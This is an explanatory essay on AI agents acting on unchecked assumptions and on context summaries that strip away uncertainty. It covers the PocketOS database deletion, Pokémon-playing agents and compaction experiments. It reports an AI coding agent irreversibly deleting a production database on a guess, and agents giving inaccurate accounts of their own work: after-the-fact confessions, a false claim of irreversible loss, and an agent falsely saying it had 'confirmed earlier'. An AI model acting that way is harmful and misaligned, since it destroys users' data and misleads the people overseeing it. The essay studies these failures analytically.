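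The incident happened on Friday 24 April 2026, though reports disagree about the date. Crane, writing on a Saturday, said it happened the previous afternoon, one day after a Railway announcement of 23 April. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25, 2026", but 25 April was a Saturday.

The accounts also differ on how much data PocketOS lost. At first the newest backup Crane could use was three months old. PocketOS restored it, and he spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data, "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*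 by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, also says the customer has all its data back. The summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* lists "significant data loss" and does not mention the recovery.

The agent assumed at least two things without checking: that deleting a volume would fix the mismatch, and that the deletion would affect only staging. Crane doesn't explain how the deletion was supposed to help. As far as his account shows, the agent reached both conclusions shortly before it acted. In the sales-report example, the time-zone guess lost its "probably" over many steps, but here there was hardly time for that. The incident is therefore good evidence that an agent will act on an unchecked assumption, but poor evidence that agents become more certain as a task goes on.

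### Checking before an irreversible step

Checking the state after this deletion would only have shown the agent that the data was gone. When nobody can undo an action, the agent has to check before acting. It could have looked up which environments used the volume and what the request does. Eleven days earlier, another Railway customer had asked for help after deleting the wrong production volume with the same request (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). The Railway employee who replied quoted a warning in the API documentation that the request permanently deletes the volume and all its data.

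By the earlier rule, an agent should skip a check only if its probability of being right is above 1 − *c*/*L*, where *c* is the time the check takes and *L* is the time lost if the agent is wrong. Crane expected it to take weeks just to reconcile the old backup with the payment records. Suppose that recovering from a wrong deletion takes four 40-hour weeks, or 9,600 minutes, and that a check takes one minute. The agent would then need to be about 99.99% sure before skipping the check. Testing whether an agent's "99.99%" was accurate would take tens of thousands of comparable cases, so in practice the agent should check before a deletion like this however sure it is.

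If someone could reverse the deletion in ten minutes, the threshold would fall to 90%. Railway has since made a similar change, adding a two-day grace period for API deletions, according to a reply on the company's behalf in sungkhum's forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*. The lower threshold applies only if somebody notices the mistake within those two days.

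### Why one guess could do so much damage

The agent's guess would have been harmless if its token had worked only for web domains. Crane says that Railway's tokens cannot be restricted in this way. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the setup process did not make it obvious which to choose, and that PocketOS ended up with the broadest. Crane had therefore also made an unchecked assumption about what the token could do.

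The API also deleted the volume immediately, without asking for confirmation, whereas a person using Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion. Crane adds, quoting Railway's documentation, that Railway kept the volume's backups in the volume itself. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also keeps off-site disaster backups, and that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable. The recovery suggests that a usable copy survived, but for more than 30 hours Railway could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

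These weaknesses were dangerous for human users too. The customer who lost a volume on 13 April was trying to resolve a conflict between two volumes and picked the wrong one. The post doesn't mention an agent. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that many users on X thought PocketOS was as much to blame as its suppliers.

A similar mistake can do almost no harm in a safer setup. A commenter in the frontpage thread posted part of a session in which Claude meant to remove one unused function but deleted the whole source file. Claude noticed and ran an undo command. According to the commenter, it was the wrong command, but it worked because the prompt had told Claude to save a version after every step.

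### What the apologies are worth

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data, it replied that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had not verified this or read Railway's documentation. Crane calls this reply a confession and treats it as proof of what went wrong. The reply is the only evidence that the agent made the staging assumption, because Crane's post reproduces the command and the reply but not the rest of the trajectory.

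The agent wrote its confession when its context already included the outcome and a question that called for an explanation. The confession could read the same whether the agent had assumed the volume belonged to staging or had gone ahead even though its activations carried information that the volume was shared. Zhang and colleagues found that models also readily produce reasons for what they have already written. A commenter in the Gemini thread suggests giving a model a made-up history of actions and asking why it took them. In the commenter's experience, the model invents motives for things it never did.

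Another commenter defends asking an agent about its failure, because the agent can read its own context and may quickly find the command that failed. That context is often very long, and some tools do not show it to the user. The argument is fair for anything the context records. If the PocketOS agent had looked up Railway's documentation, the lookup would be in the trajectory, so anyone with the full log could check the agent's statement that it hadn't. They could not use the log in the same way to settle whether the agent had regarded its conclusion as a guess.

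The confession may also be too harsh. The agent wrote that it had violated every principle it was given, and quoted a rule against running destructive git commands unless the user requests them. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the agent was applying the rule's intent, after the event, to an action its wording didn't cover. The agent also quoted an instruction never to guess, which fits better.

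Gemini CLI's apology was just as emphatic: "I have failed you completely and catastrophically." It then called the loss irreversible, but if Gupta's later message is genuine, the files were still on his disk.

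## Pokémon-playing agents and their own notes

Agents that play Pokémon work for weeks, and anyone can watch them on the streaming site Twitch, whereas the agent at PocketOS did its damage in nine seconds and outsiders saw little of its trajectory. In these video games the player explores towns and caves, collects and trains creatures, wins badges from eight "gym leaders" and then beats a champion. David Hershey, who built Claude Plays Pokémon at Anthropic, wanted to see how Claude handles very long tasks, according to Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay*.

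An agent's beliefs about a Pokémon game are easy to check because the emulator (a program that imitates the original console) holds the full state of the game in memory, and fans have documented the games in detail. A false belief seldom ends the game, so the agent can go on holding it. A whole run is far too long for the agent's context, so it has to rely on its own notes and summaries.

### What Gemini could read

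In 2025 Joel Zhang, a developer independent of Google, had Gemini 2.5 Pro play Pokémon Blue. It finished the game twice, first in 813 hours and then in 406.5. Google describes the scaffold in *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, 2025). The model received a screenshot, text taken from the emulator's memory, and a map that filled in as it explored. It also read several kinds of text that Gemini itself had written:

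- its recent actions, which a summary replaced every 100 turns
- older summaries, which the system compressed again every 1,000 turns
- three main goals, plus others for things like exploration and contingency plans
- comments from a second instance of Gemini, which read the same context every 25 turns, criticised the play and tried to point out hallucinations

Suppose the model guesses at turn 40 that a guard will never move. After turn 100, its original reasoning is gone, and the guess remains only if the summary mentions it. After turn 1,000, the guess remains only if the summary of the summaries mentions it. Either summary could omit the word "probably". The model could also immediately turn the guess into a goal, such as "find a way around the guard".

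*A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (Peleg Pelc, Kaminka and Goldberg, 2026) redraws Google's description as a formal diagram of everything the model reads. The diagram has places for actions, summaries, critiques and the map, but none for how sure the model is of a claim or what evidence supports it. The model could still include this information in a summary, but the scaffold didn't require it to. The map is more reliable than the summaries because the scaffold fills it in from the emulator's memory.

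### The missing tea

In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard lets the player pass in exchange for a drink from a vending machine. In the later remakes, FireRed and LeafGreen, he wants an item called TEA, which doesn't exist in Blue. At several points Gemini concluded that it needed the TEA and spent many hours searching for it or trying to give it to the guard.

The false belief came from training, where Gemini had learned about both versions and mixed them up. Misreading images is an unlikely cause, since Gemini got most of its information as text. It played about as well when Zhang removed the images for part of the game.

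Searching for the TEA was also a poor way to find out that it didn't exist. Suppose the model is 95% sure that the TEA exists and thinks it equally likely to be in any of 20 places. After searching ten of them without finding it, the model should still be about 90% sure that it exists. Its confidence should fall below 50% only after the nineteenth. A careful reasoner who started out that confident would also have searched for a long time.

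The agent should have offered the guard an ordinary drink first, which would have been a much better test and takes a few minutes. Even at 95% confidence, the remaining 5% chance of wasting ten hours on a search is an expected loss of 30 minutes.

For the second run, Gemini was prompted to play as someone completely new to the game and to disregard what it knew about events and item locations. The Gemini Team think this at least partly worked, because the model avoided several hallucinations from other games, though it may also have lost useful knowledge in a few critical places. The second run took half as long, but it used a newer version of the model and a finished scaffold, so the shorter time is weak evidence of the prompt's effect.

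### Context poisoning

The Gemini Team call the worst of these fixations "context poisoning". False information about the game gets into many parts of the context, including the goals and summaries, and can take a very long time to undo. Meanwhile, the model pursues impossible or irrelevant goals. In one case it proposed walking into a house and out again to get a guard to move. In others it deliberately let its whole team faint instead of trying to walk out. This sent it back to the nearest Pokémon Center, where creatures heal, and cost it half its money.

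The team do not trace how the model recovers from a poisoned context, but the set-up suggests why recovery is slow. If the model removes "find the TEA" from its goals while a summary still says that the guard wants TEA, it may put the goal back the next time it reads the summary. The goal and the summary also look like separate pieces of evidence, although both come from the same guess.

The critic can't help much. It can catch a mistake that something else in the context contradicts, such as a plan to walk through a wall that the map shows. But if the goals and summaries agree that the guard wants TEA, the context contains nothing to contradict them, and as another instance of the same model, the critic has probably memorised the same remakes. According to the team, fixations that came from the critic or from goal-setting were not uncommon.

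A similar problem appears in *Research Notes*, an account of running Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on Pokémon Red. The critic was sometimes very helpful in getting the player out of loops, but it occasionally picked up a hallucination from the main conversation, treated it as fact, and repeated it to the player as if it were independent advice. Neither account reports how often the critic helped or how often it did harm.

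Some of the repetition may not involve belief. Once the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, Gemini tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans, which resembles self-conditioning. The team call this observation anecdotal.

### Claude Opus 4.5 and the key on the floor

Claude Plays Pokémon uses a simpler scaffold, and Claude depends more on its own vision and notes. By December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 was detecting repeated failures sooner than earlier models. It got through Viridian Forest and Mt. Moon with little trouble, though they had taken its predecessors days or weeks. Accurate notes let it repeat a long journey without getting lost, but a single wrong assumption in a note could delay it for days.

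Claude also spent about four days, or 8,000 reasoning steps, circling one gym. To get in, it had to use a move called CUT on a small tree. Claude picked the right move but tried to use it on the gym's roof, and it walked past the tree while looking for an open path. It eventually gave up and played another part of the game. When it returned more than 13,000 steps later, it found the tree almost immediately. A false note may have contributed, but Claude may also have overlooked what was on the screen because it was looking for something else.

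The role of belief is clearer in Silph Co., a large office building where Opus 4.5 spent just over 50,000 steps. Julian Bradshaw and a friend followed the stream and describe the episode in *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* (2026). Claude was convinced that items lying on the ground were worthless, but the key it needed was one of them. The scaffold gave characters and items a small text label, but Claude often didn't see the key or mistook it for an unimportant character. The belief was hard to correct because it discouraged Claude from picking up the item that would have disproved it. After weeks, Claude picked up the key anyway, for no reason that the observers could see.

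A mansion later in the game took another 112,000 steps. Claude could not work out which switches opened which barriers, and it kept writing its mistakes into its notes. According to *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow-up*, Claude had all eight badges by step 230,000 but was stuck in Victory Road, the cave before the final battles. The two buildings had taken about 70% of the run.

The notes were also useful. Claude had left behind an item it needed to push boulders, and when it realised this much later, it used the directions in its notes to go back and fetch it quickly.

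### Poor eyesight or false belief?

Claude Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps and then stayed there for months. The puzzles there require pushing boulders onto floor switches. Bradshaw and the friend say the model could not see the switches. A commenter on their account disagrees, recalling that Opus 4.6 often noticed that the switch tile looked different and sometimes suggested it might be a switch, but usually dismissed it as an item or decoration. At one point it wrote a correct description of a switch in its notes, which helped with later puzzles, but then deleted the description while tidying the notes.

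If the reader is right, better vision would not have been enough, because the model already had the correct hypothesis and did not test it. Later results give each side some support. Claude Opus 4.7 could see the switches, and in May 2026 it became the first Claude to finish Pokémon Red. But in one puzzle it took nearly a day to work out that it should keep pushing a boulder to the left, although its notes and saved screenshots showed a switch there.

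Memorised knowledge can also cause errors that look like vision problems. In Cerulean City, Opus 4.7 walked past a Pokémon Center because it mistook the building for a shop. The sign said "Poké", but the roof was blue, like the roofs of shops in later Pokémon games. According to Bradshaw and the friend, every model makes this mistake at first. Opus 4.7 corrected it with the help of a screenshot it had saved. If it had saved only a written note that "the blue building is the shop", it would have recorded the mistake without the evidence that helped correct it.

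Opus 4.7 still formed false beliefs, but it seems to have lost less time to them. In Silph Co. it mistook a door for a conveyor belt and couldn't work out how to use its key. It left to do something else and solved the problem when it returned. Its readiness to leave also led it to abandon some puzzles it could have solved by staying.

It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from the model. Hershey had added tools for zooming in and saving screenshots, and had removed a critic that reviewed Claude's play. The scaffold also now let Claude press more buttons in one step, so step counts are not comparable with earlier runs. Opus 4.7 was also lucky that it never taught any of its creatures DIG, a move that earlier Claudes had used to escape from caves, which undid their progress on the puzzles inside. The evidence for each of these models comes mainly from a single long run, and nobody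 knows how the older ones would do with the new tools.

Comparisons with Gemini are even weaker. Zhang asks readers of his project page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), not to treat the project as a benchmark, because the two agents have different tools and receive different information. He also intervened during the first run. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* quotes him as saying that he improved Gemini's general reasoning but gave no specific hints or walkthroughs.

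For *On Getting Unstuck*, a blogger asked Opus 4.7 about the earlier Claude models' troubles. It answered that the common theme was writing down a false belief and then acting as though it were true. That fits the Silph Co. and mansion episodes. But Opus 4.7 has no special access to why earlier models acted as they did, so its answer is an interpretation, like the PocketOS agent's confession.

### Fable 5 with and without a memorised plot

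Anthropic reports that a later model, Fable 5, finished FireRed using only screenshots, without maps or navigation aids. Anthropic published no logs or step counts, so Qingze Hu (2026), in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, built a similar scaffold and ran the first part of the game. Each turn, Fable 5 received one screenshot and its own notes, and every 20 turns a summary replaced the history. The model won the first badge at turn 1,785.

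In the prompt, Hu told the model to treat its notes as past guesses and to re-test any note that said it was stuck. Hu had added this rule after an earlier run in which a small model wrote "All movement directions fail" in its notes, then followed that note over the live screen for more than 1,800 turns, until Hu abandoned the run. This is the most direct example of a false note disrupting an agent's play for a long time, although the small model may also have had trouble reading the screen.

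The prompt also told Fable 5 not to rely on memorised knowledge of Pokémon, but at turn 78 the model wrote in its notes that it would have to collect "Oak's Parcel", an item that did not appear in the game until 141 turns later. Its memory was correct, unlike Gemini's memory of the TEA. When rereading its notes, a model can't tell these two cases apart unless it also recorded whether the information came from the screen or from training.

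Hu ran the same scaffold on *The Brave Wanderer*, a fan-made game with almost no guides online, to see how Fable 5 would do without such memories. Hu reports that the model got only to the middle of the first mission in 2,000 turns. It used the word "blocked" 905 times, compared with 264 in FireRed, though the new game's maps were also harder. It updated its notes about as often as before and used them to record lessons, such as trying another way when a conversation repeated. Hu attributes most of the model's difficulty to trouble turning images into a mental map of the area.

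In Hu's account of the two Fable 5 runs, no false note lasted as long as the small model's did. Long-lived false notes may have become rarer, but 2,000 turns is a short run compared with the 50,000 steps Opus 4.5 spent in Silph Co. Hu also never ran Fable 5 without the instruction to doubt its notes.

Fable 5 lost track of something it had seen. At turn 456 of the fan-made game, it stood in front of what it called a "PokeCenter-like building" and walked on. At turn 1,968, its notes listed an unexplored staircase that might lead to "town/PokeCenter?". The question mark accurately reflected the model's uncertainty, but the model was uncertain only because it had not kept the earlier observation.

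## How summaries and stored memories lose uncertainty

Gemini's summaries of its Pokémon game could drop the word "probably" and leave no sign that it had been there. Coding and office agents rely on similar summaries, as does memory software that saves facts from one conversation for use in another. Experiments from 2026 show that both the summaries and the memory software can present an uncertain claim as fact. Summaries can also add unrequested plans or make a well-supported conclusion seem uncertain.

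### How compaction works

Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, describe what Codex does when its context nears the limit of what the model can read:

1. The scaffold compares the size of the context with a threshold somewhat below the model's limit.
2. Once the context passes the threshold, the scaffold sends the whole history to the model with a fixed prompt that asks for a summary.
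3. The summary replaces the history, and the agent continues from there.
4. When the context fills up again, the model summarises the new history together with the old summary.

Agents often keep the full transcript in storage, but the model no longer reads it. Summarising the whole transcript afresh each time would avoid building summaries on summaries, but Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that reducing 800,000 tokens to 100,000 with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes. Codex shows users a warning that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

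The summariser also has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what the agent will need. In an example from Tirmazi and colleagues, a user asks Codex to fix an error. The model writes that it sees the issue on line 42, changes the file and runs the tests, and the long test output triggers compaction. If the summary keeps the diagnosis but drops the test output, the agent loses the evidence that could show the diagnosis was wrong.

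In a good summary, the sales-report agent would write that the time-zone setting is a possible cause it has not checked, and that the test data might be wrong instead. A summary with only "cause: time-zone setting" is shorter and still looks complete.

### Why qualifiers disappear

Developers tune compression methods for task accuracy, speed and token count. As Kwon (2026), in *FACTWASH*, points out, a summary can do well on all three while dropping who made a claim and how sure they were. Kwon tested this on mem0, software that extracts facts from conversations and stores them. One note changed as follows:

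- **Before:** "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg"
- **After:** a flat statement that Alice became an administrator "around late July or early August 2026" and still has that access.

mem0 stored the rumour as a fact and added a date that the note did not contain. Kwon's checking program flagged five of the eight memories that mem0 made from such hearsay. It also wrongly flagged one of five memories made from confident statements, so the result is only a rough guide.

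Models may also treat the qualifier as unimportant. Kwon showed Claude Haiku 4.5 stored memories with their sources and asked whether each memory would mislead a later reader. Haiku missed 14 of the 20 that a human labeller had flagged, and Claude Sonnet 5 missed half. Their explanations included comments such as "accurately captures the core fact". A model that overlooks a missing qualifier when checking for problems probably also overlooks one when writing a summary.

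The wording of a qualifier may affect whether a summary keeps it. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) reports that compressing the transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos mainly removed conversational expressions of doubt, while formal ones changed less. If the same happens when agents summarize their notes, the doubt in "hmm, maybe it's the time zone" is more likely to be lost than the doubt in "cause unconfirmed".

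Invented or wrongly inferred claims can be a bigger problem in stored memories than lost qualifiers. Among 20 bad memories from conversations that Kwon had written to contain hearsay, 11 had lost a qualifier, a source or something similar. Among 29 bad memories from real business emails, only two had, and the other 27 contained claims that the model had invented or wrongly inferred. For example, the model recorded that Lynn worked with Steve in logistics, when the sender had only asked the two of them whether logistics could build a report. Kwon was the only person who labelled the emails, and a second pass over 40 of them matched the first only 70% of the time.

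### What agents do with a flat claim

Losing a qualifier does harm only if the agent would have heeded it. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested this with an agent that decides who can use a computer system. The agent's memory wrongly described a user called Alice as an administrator. When the memory contained no qualifier, all five tested models wrongly granted 81% of her requests. When it described her as "probably" an administrator, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 granted none, and the other three granted between 24% and 40%.

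The word "reportedly" had almost no effect. Four of the models granted as many requests with it as they did for a flat statement. Kwon then read the reasons three models gave. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B never mentioned the doubt when they approved a request. Sonnet mentioned it in 18 of 19 approvals, so stating the doubt did not reduce its reliance on the statement.

A memory can also mislead because it is out of date. In another test, Alice had been an administrator but lost the role in a conversation that the agent never saw. The memory software still listed her as an administrator, without qualification, and the agent wrongly granted 69% of her requests with mem0 and 75% with a similar product, LangMem. When the conversation included the correction, both products stored it and the agent wrongly granted none.

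Instructing the memory software to preserve the speaker's doubt cut wrong grants based on hearsay from 45% to 10%, without making the software hedge confident statements. Adding a note that an unhedged claim was unverified worked less reliably and had no effect on two of the five models.

These tests are artificial because the memory was the agent's only evidence about Alice. When Kwon gave three of the models a staff directory with her correct role, they followed the directory and made no wrong grants. A second source can therefore prevent errors even when the agent's memory no longer records the uncertainty.

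### Labelled fields and bracketed asides

If compression removes doubts that look like asides, writing them differently might save them. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, wrote 60 uncertain claims in two forms. For the time-zone guess, the forms would look like this:

- **Labelled fields**, each on its own line: "The time-zone setting broke the test / SOURCE: error log / CERTAINTY: unverified"
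- **Bracketed aside:** "The time-zone setting broke the test (per error log; unverified)"

Kwon mixed each claim with seven routine notes, such as the time of a weekly meeting, and had a Claude model compress all eight into 25 or 12 words. A separate instance of the model then read only the summary and labeled how the claim appeared: as an established fact, with its uncertainty, or not at all. Three repeats at each length gave 360 trials per form for each model.

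On Haiku 4.5, the uncertainty survived in 30.3% of trials with labelled fields and 14.4% with bracketed asides. On Sonnet 4.5, it survived in 56.1% and 40.8%. The gain was spread across many claims. On Haiku, labelled fields did better for 37 claims and bracketed asides for two, with 21 ties. On Sonnet, the split was 30 to eight, with 22 ties.

The remaining trials include two different failures. If a summary drops a claim entirely, the agent may have to work it out again. If the summary keeps the claim as a bare fact, the agent may build on it. Haiku's results with the 25-word limit show the difference:

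| What happened to the claim | Labelled fields | Bracketed aside |
|---|---|---|
| Kept with its uncertainty | 44% | 21% |
| Kept as a bare fact | 11% | 28% |
| Dropped | 45% | 52% |

With labels, about one in five of the claims that Haiku kept became bare facts, compared with nearly three in five with asides. With both word limits combined, about half of Haiku's improvement with labels came from fewer bare facts and half from fewer dropped claims. Sonnet dropped about 35% of claims in either form, so its improvement came from fewer bare facts.

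The advantage depends on a tight length limit. At looser limits it was small, and Kwon does not claim an advantage there. In an early version with one note and room for a sentence or two, the model dropped nothing and its output was longer than the original.

Labels also helped less when sources disagreed. In one claim, the sales team reported that a company's Helsinki office owned a client relationship, but the account plan listed Berlin. A single SOURCE field has to hold both accounts. On Sonnet, labels made almost no difference for the seven claims of this kind. This is a serious limit for debugging, where an agent is often uncertain because two explanations both have some support.

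### How strong is the evidence for labels?

The two forms differ in several ways, so Kwon tested four others. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the share of trials in which the uncertainty remained.

| Change | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding labels to text already on separate lines | +9.7 | +12.8 |
| Taking the doubt out of its brackets | +6.7 | +12.8 |
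| Then writing it in full sentences | +12.5 | +0.6 |
| Padding the aside with irrelevant words | +0.8 | −10.3 |

Labels helped both Haiku and Sonnet, but extra length did not. Full sentences such as "This came from the error log. It is unverified." did about as well as labels overall, though Haiku benefited mainly from the wording and Sonnet mainly from removing the brackets. Labels have the practical advantage that a simple program can check whether someone has filled them in.

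Kwon lists nine withdrawn conclusions, three of which had at some point been the paper's title claim. Two came from tests on a first set of only ten claims, all about office work. Those tests suggested that the effect disappeared under a stricter analysis and that it existed on only some Claude models. With 60 claims, the difference on Sonnet rose from 3.7 to 15.3 points. Two more withdrawn conclusions were explanations of why the format works. Separately, a bug in the scoring program had discarded some of the clearest cases of surviving doubt, which inflated an early result from 4.0 to 9.3 points.

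After so many changes, the best evidence is a replication. Kwon wrote 60 new claims, published a prediction before running them on Haiku, and found a difference of 15.6 points. Labels did better than asides for 38 claims and worse for one. However, Kwon wrote both sets of claims, and the breakdown in the table has not been replicated.

The experiment also relies on Claude models to judge Claude's summaries. Rescoring 1,941 memories with Haiku alone changed few verdicts, but Haiku could share a bias with the other Claude models. Labelled fields also did better overall when scored by a word-matching program that uses no model, but the program does not count the labels as signs of doubt, so it could not confirm their separate contribution. Kwon also judged 50 results by hand and agreed with the model judge on 86%, but that sample is too small to rule out a judging error as large as the effect.

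### Plans that the environment never supported

Summaries also contain things that were never in the history. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and found that 21 included a request for decisions or next steps. A summariser that follows such a prompt has to decide what the agent should do next.

To see what this produces, they ran GPT-5.6 Luna three times on each of 90 tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, handled compaction. Min and Chen counted a summary entry as supported if its content came from the environment's outputs or from the previous summary. A model called Jev, which answers questions with a probability instead of text, sorted the 26,881 entries:

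| Section of the summary | Entries | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Open to-do items | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1% |

An entry counted as unsupported can still be correct. For example, OpenClaw copies the user's original instruction into the list of pending requests, but that instruction did not count as a source because it stays in the context after compaction. Jev also tends to reject supported entries, so these percentages are upper limits.

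An unsupported plan is also different from an uncertain factual claim. Evidence can make a claim such as "The time-zone setting broke the test" more or less likely to be true. "Send Leslie the movie list" is an instruction, which may or may not suit the user's request but can't be true or false. The 67.7% figure therefore measures how often the summariser wrote plans of its own, not how often it turned a guess into a fact.

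Such plans can still mislead an agent. Min and Chen excluded nine failed runs from a scenario with a faulty reference solution and traced the other 35 back to the action that caused each failure. In 29 of them, that action carried out a specific summary entry. Of these entries, 22 were unsupported, three contradicted the environment and four were supported.

In 15 of the 29 runs, the summary changed the meaning of the task. One user asked the agent to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". The summary turned this into an instruction to send the movie list, and the agent sent every title it had found, including ones the friend had not asked for. The three contradictions are the closest cases to an agent treating a false claim as fact. In one, the summary recorded the wrong total for payments to a roommate, and the agent used that total in its answer.

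The link between unsupported entries and failure is weaker than it appears from these numbers. Nine of the 35 runs came from variants of one task, and the tracing did not cover successful runs, where agents also follow summary entries. Language models checked 298 entries about decisions and to-do items and judged 90.6% of the unsupported ones and 92.2% of the supported ones correct, so a missing source is weak evidence that an entry is wrong.

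### Pruning the summary

Min and Chen propose Source-Judged Compaction, which removes unsupported entries without changing the agent or the summariser:

1. The summariser writes its usual summary.
2. A program splits the summary into entries and searches the environment's outputs for passages relevant to each one.
3. Jev estimates the probability that each entry contains information from those outputs or from the previous summary.
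4. The program deletes entries that score below 0.5 and leaves the rest unchanged.

The agent then reads the pruned summary, and the next compaction builds on it. The program has to prune every new summary because the summariser keeps writing new unsupported entries. Each summary contained about four unsupported entries on decisions and to-do items, even though only about a fifth of such entries reappeared in the next summary.

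Min and Chen tested the method on AppWorld and on OfficeBench, a set of office tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks that the agent solved in all three attempts.

| Tasks and model | No compaction | Ordinary summary | Pruned summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6 | 64.3 | 73.2 |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 73.8 | 55.4 | 62.5 |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.8 | 68.4 | 73.7 |
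| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 72.6 | 74.7 | 76.8 |

Pruning improved all four results by 2.1 to 8.9 points. Average success over single attempts rose in three settings and fell by one point in the fourth. But when the summariser itself was the judge, pruning gave worse results than no pruning in three of the four settings.

Deleting entries helps even though about nine in ten of them are correct, and one task suggests why. A user wanted a copy of yesterday's habit log, "except I did not meditate today". The summary recorded a decision to leave meditation out, and the agent deleted that line in two of three runs. With the entry gone, the agent went back to the user's words, and it set meditation to "no" in all three runs. Deletion worked here because the original instruction was still in the context. It would help less with a guess whose evidence was no longer there.

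Pruning would also do little to keep the time-zone guess tentative, because the program only deletes claims and never adds a qualifier such as "probably". The entry "the log shows UTC, so the time-zone setting is wrong" contains a real observation, so the program would probably keep all of it, including the unproven conclusion. The previous summary counts as a source, so a guess that stays in one summary counts as supported at the next compaction.

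### When compaction reopens a settled question

Compaction can also make an agent doubt something it had worked out correctly. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) describes a case from a coding session with Qwen3.8-27B, an open model. The user wanted to copy text with the mouse from a coding tool called Pi and paste it without stray line breaks and spaces. After a long investigation, the agent decided to write an extension that would intercept Pi's copy function. Compaction happened before it had written any of the code. Afterwards, it built a workaround and told the user that there was no way to intercept the copy.

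Woolford and Suzuki froze the session just before the compaction and restarted it many times. A run counted as keeping its direction if the agent delivered an extension that intercepted Pi's copy function:

| Compaction method | Runs that kept the direction |
|---|---|
| None | 15 of 15 |
| transparent-compact-pi, which keeps the agent's visible words in full | 24 of 35 |
| Pi's default, a summary written by the model | 13 of 35 |
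| pi-vcc, a shortened digest made without a model | 12 of 35 |

All three methods removed the agent's private reasoning, the only place where it had stated its decision. Pi's default summariser did not receive that reasoning, and 26 of its 35 summaries described the solution as impossible, without qualification. Some agents then treated the summary's conclusion as their own finding, and one wrote "I confirmed earlier" about a claim that appeared only in the summary. The agent had to decide the question again, and in most of these runs it chose the wrong answer.

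The false summaries do not explain all the results. In the Qwen runs, the assessment of the solution in a summary had no clear link to the outcome, and several agents overturned strongly negative assessments. On a second model, GPT-6.1 Terra, none of the 20 runs with Pi's default summary kept the direction, compared with 14 of 20 with a version of transparent-compact-pi that could not recover earlier reasoning.

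In the 15 runs without compaction, six agents also worried that intercepting the copy function might be impossible or unwise, but their earlier reasoning was still in the context and they soon settled the matter. After compaction, an agent could easily find the same doubt again by reading Pi's code, but the summary had not preserved the earlier reasoning, so the agent had to work out the answer a second time. A summary therefore needs to record which doubts the agent has resolved, and how, as well as which remain open.

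This is a single case, and Woolford and Suzuki noticed it because compaction had gone wrong, so the results do not show how often agents abandon good solutions. They also developed transparent-compact-pi, but they registered their predictions in advance, and the judges, instances of Claude Opus, did not know which method each run had used. The comparison with uncompacted runs is strong evidence that compaction contributed to the change of direction.

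Keeping original text seems to help because it preserves clues to what the agent was doing. Even when Woolford and Suzuki blocked access to the earlier reasoning, 40 of 70 Qwen runs with transparent-compact-pi kept their direction, compared with 25 of 70 for the other two methods together. In *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) developed another method that selects original messages and links them, so that keeping a diagnosis can bring back the error output behind it.

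The full version of transparent-compact-pi also lets the agent search its old reasoning. In six runs, the agent recovered the original plan this way. In five of them, it searched soon after compaction and kept its direction. In the sixth, it searched only after committing to another approach. The search returned the plan, but the agent still told the user that the built-in copy could not be replaced.

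## Research agents that settle on one explanation early

An agent can settle on an answer too soon even when its context still holds everything it has read. A research agent, which answers questions by searching for documents and reading them, chooses each search partly based on its conclusions so far. An early mistake can therefore keep it from finding the evidence that would correct it. Premature commitment means settling on one interpretation early enough to prevent useful revision.

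Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, wrote small collections of fictional documents in which an agent can settle on one explanation too early. One question asks which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. Suppose the agent assumes that the curator sat on the organising committee. It searches for the committee, finds the name Ilsa Kalvane, looks up her biography and arrives at a firm called Meridian Analytics. Each search follows sensibly from the one before, but the curator was Dagny Hollman, who led a visiting delegation and later founded Cobalt Laboratories. A page about that delegation was the second result of the agent's first search.

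### Starting from a dead end or a wrong hunch

To measure how hard it is for an agent to leave a wrong path, Xiao and Yu gave agents a made-up history of ten searches pursuing Meridian Analytics or a similar dead end, then allowed them 12 more tool calls. A run counted as changing course if at least one new search returned mostly documents from the right path. For comparison, other runs began with an equally long history of searches on irrelevant documents.

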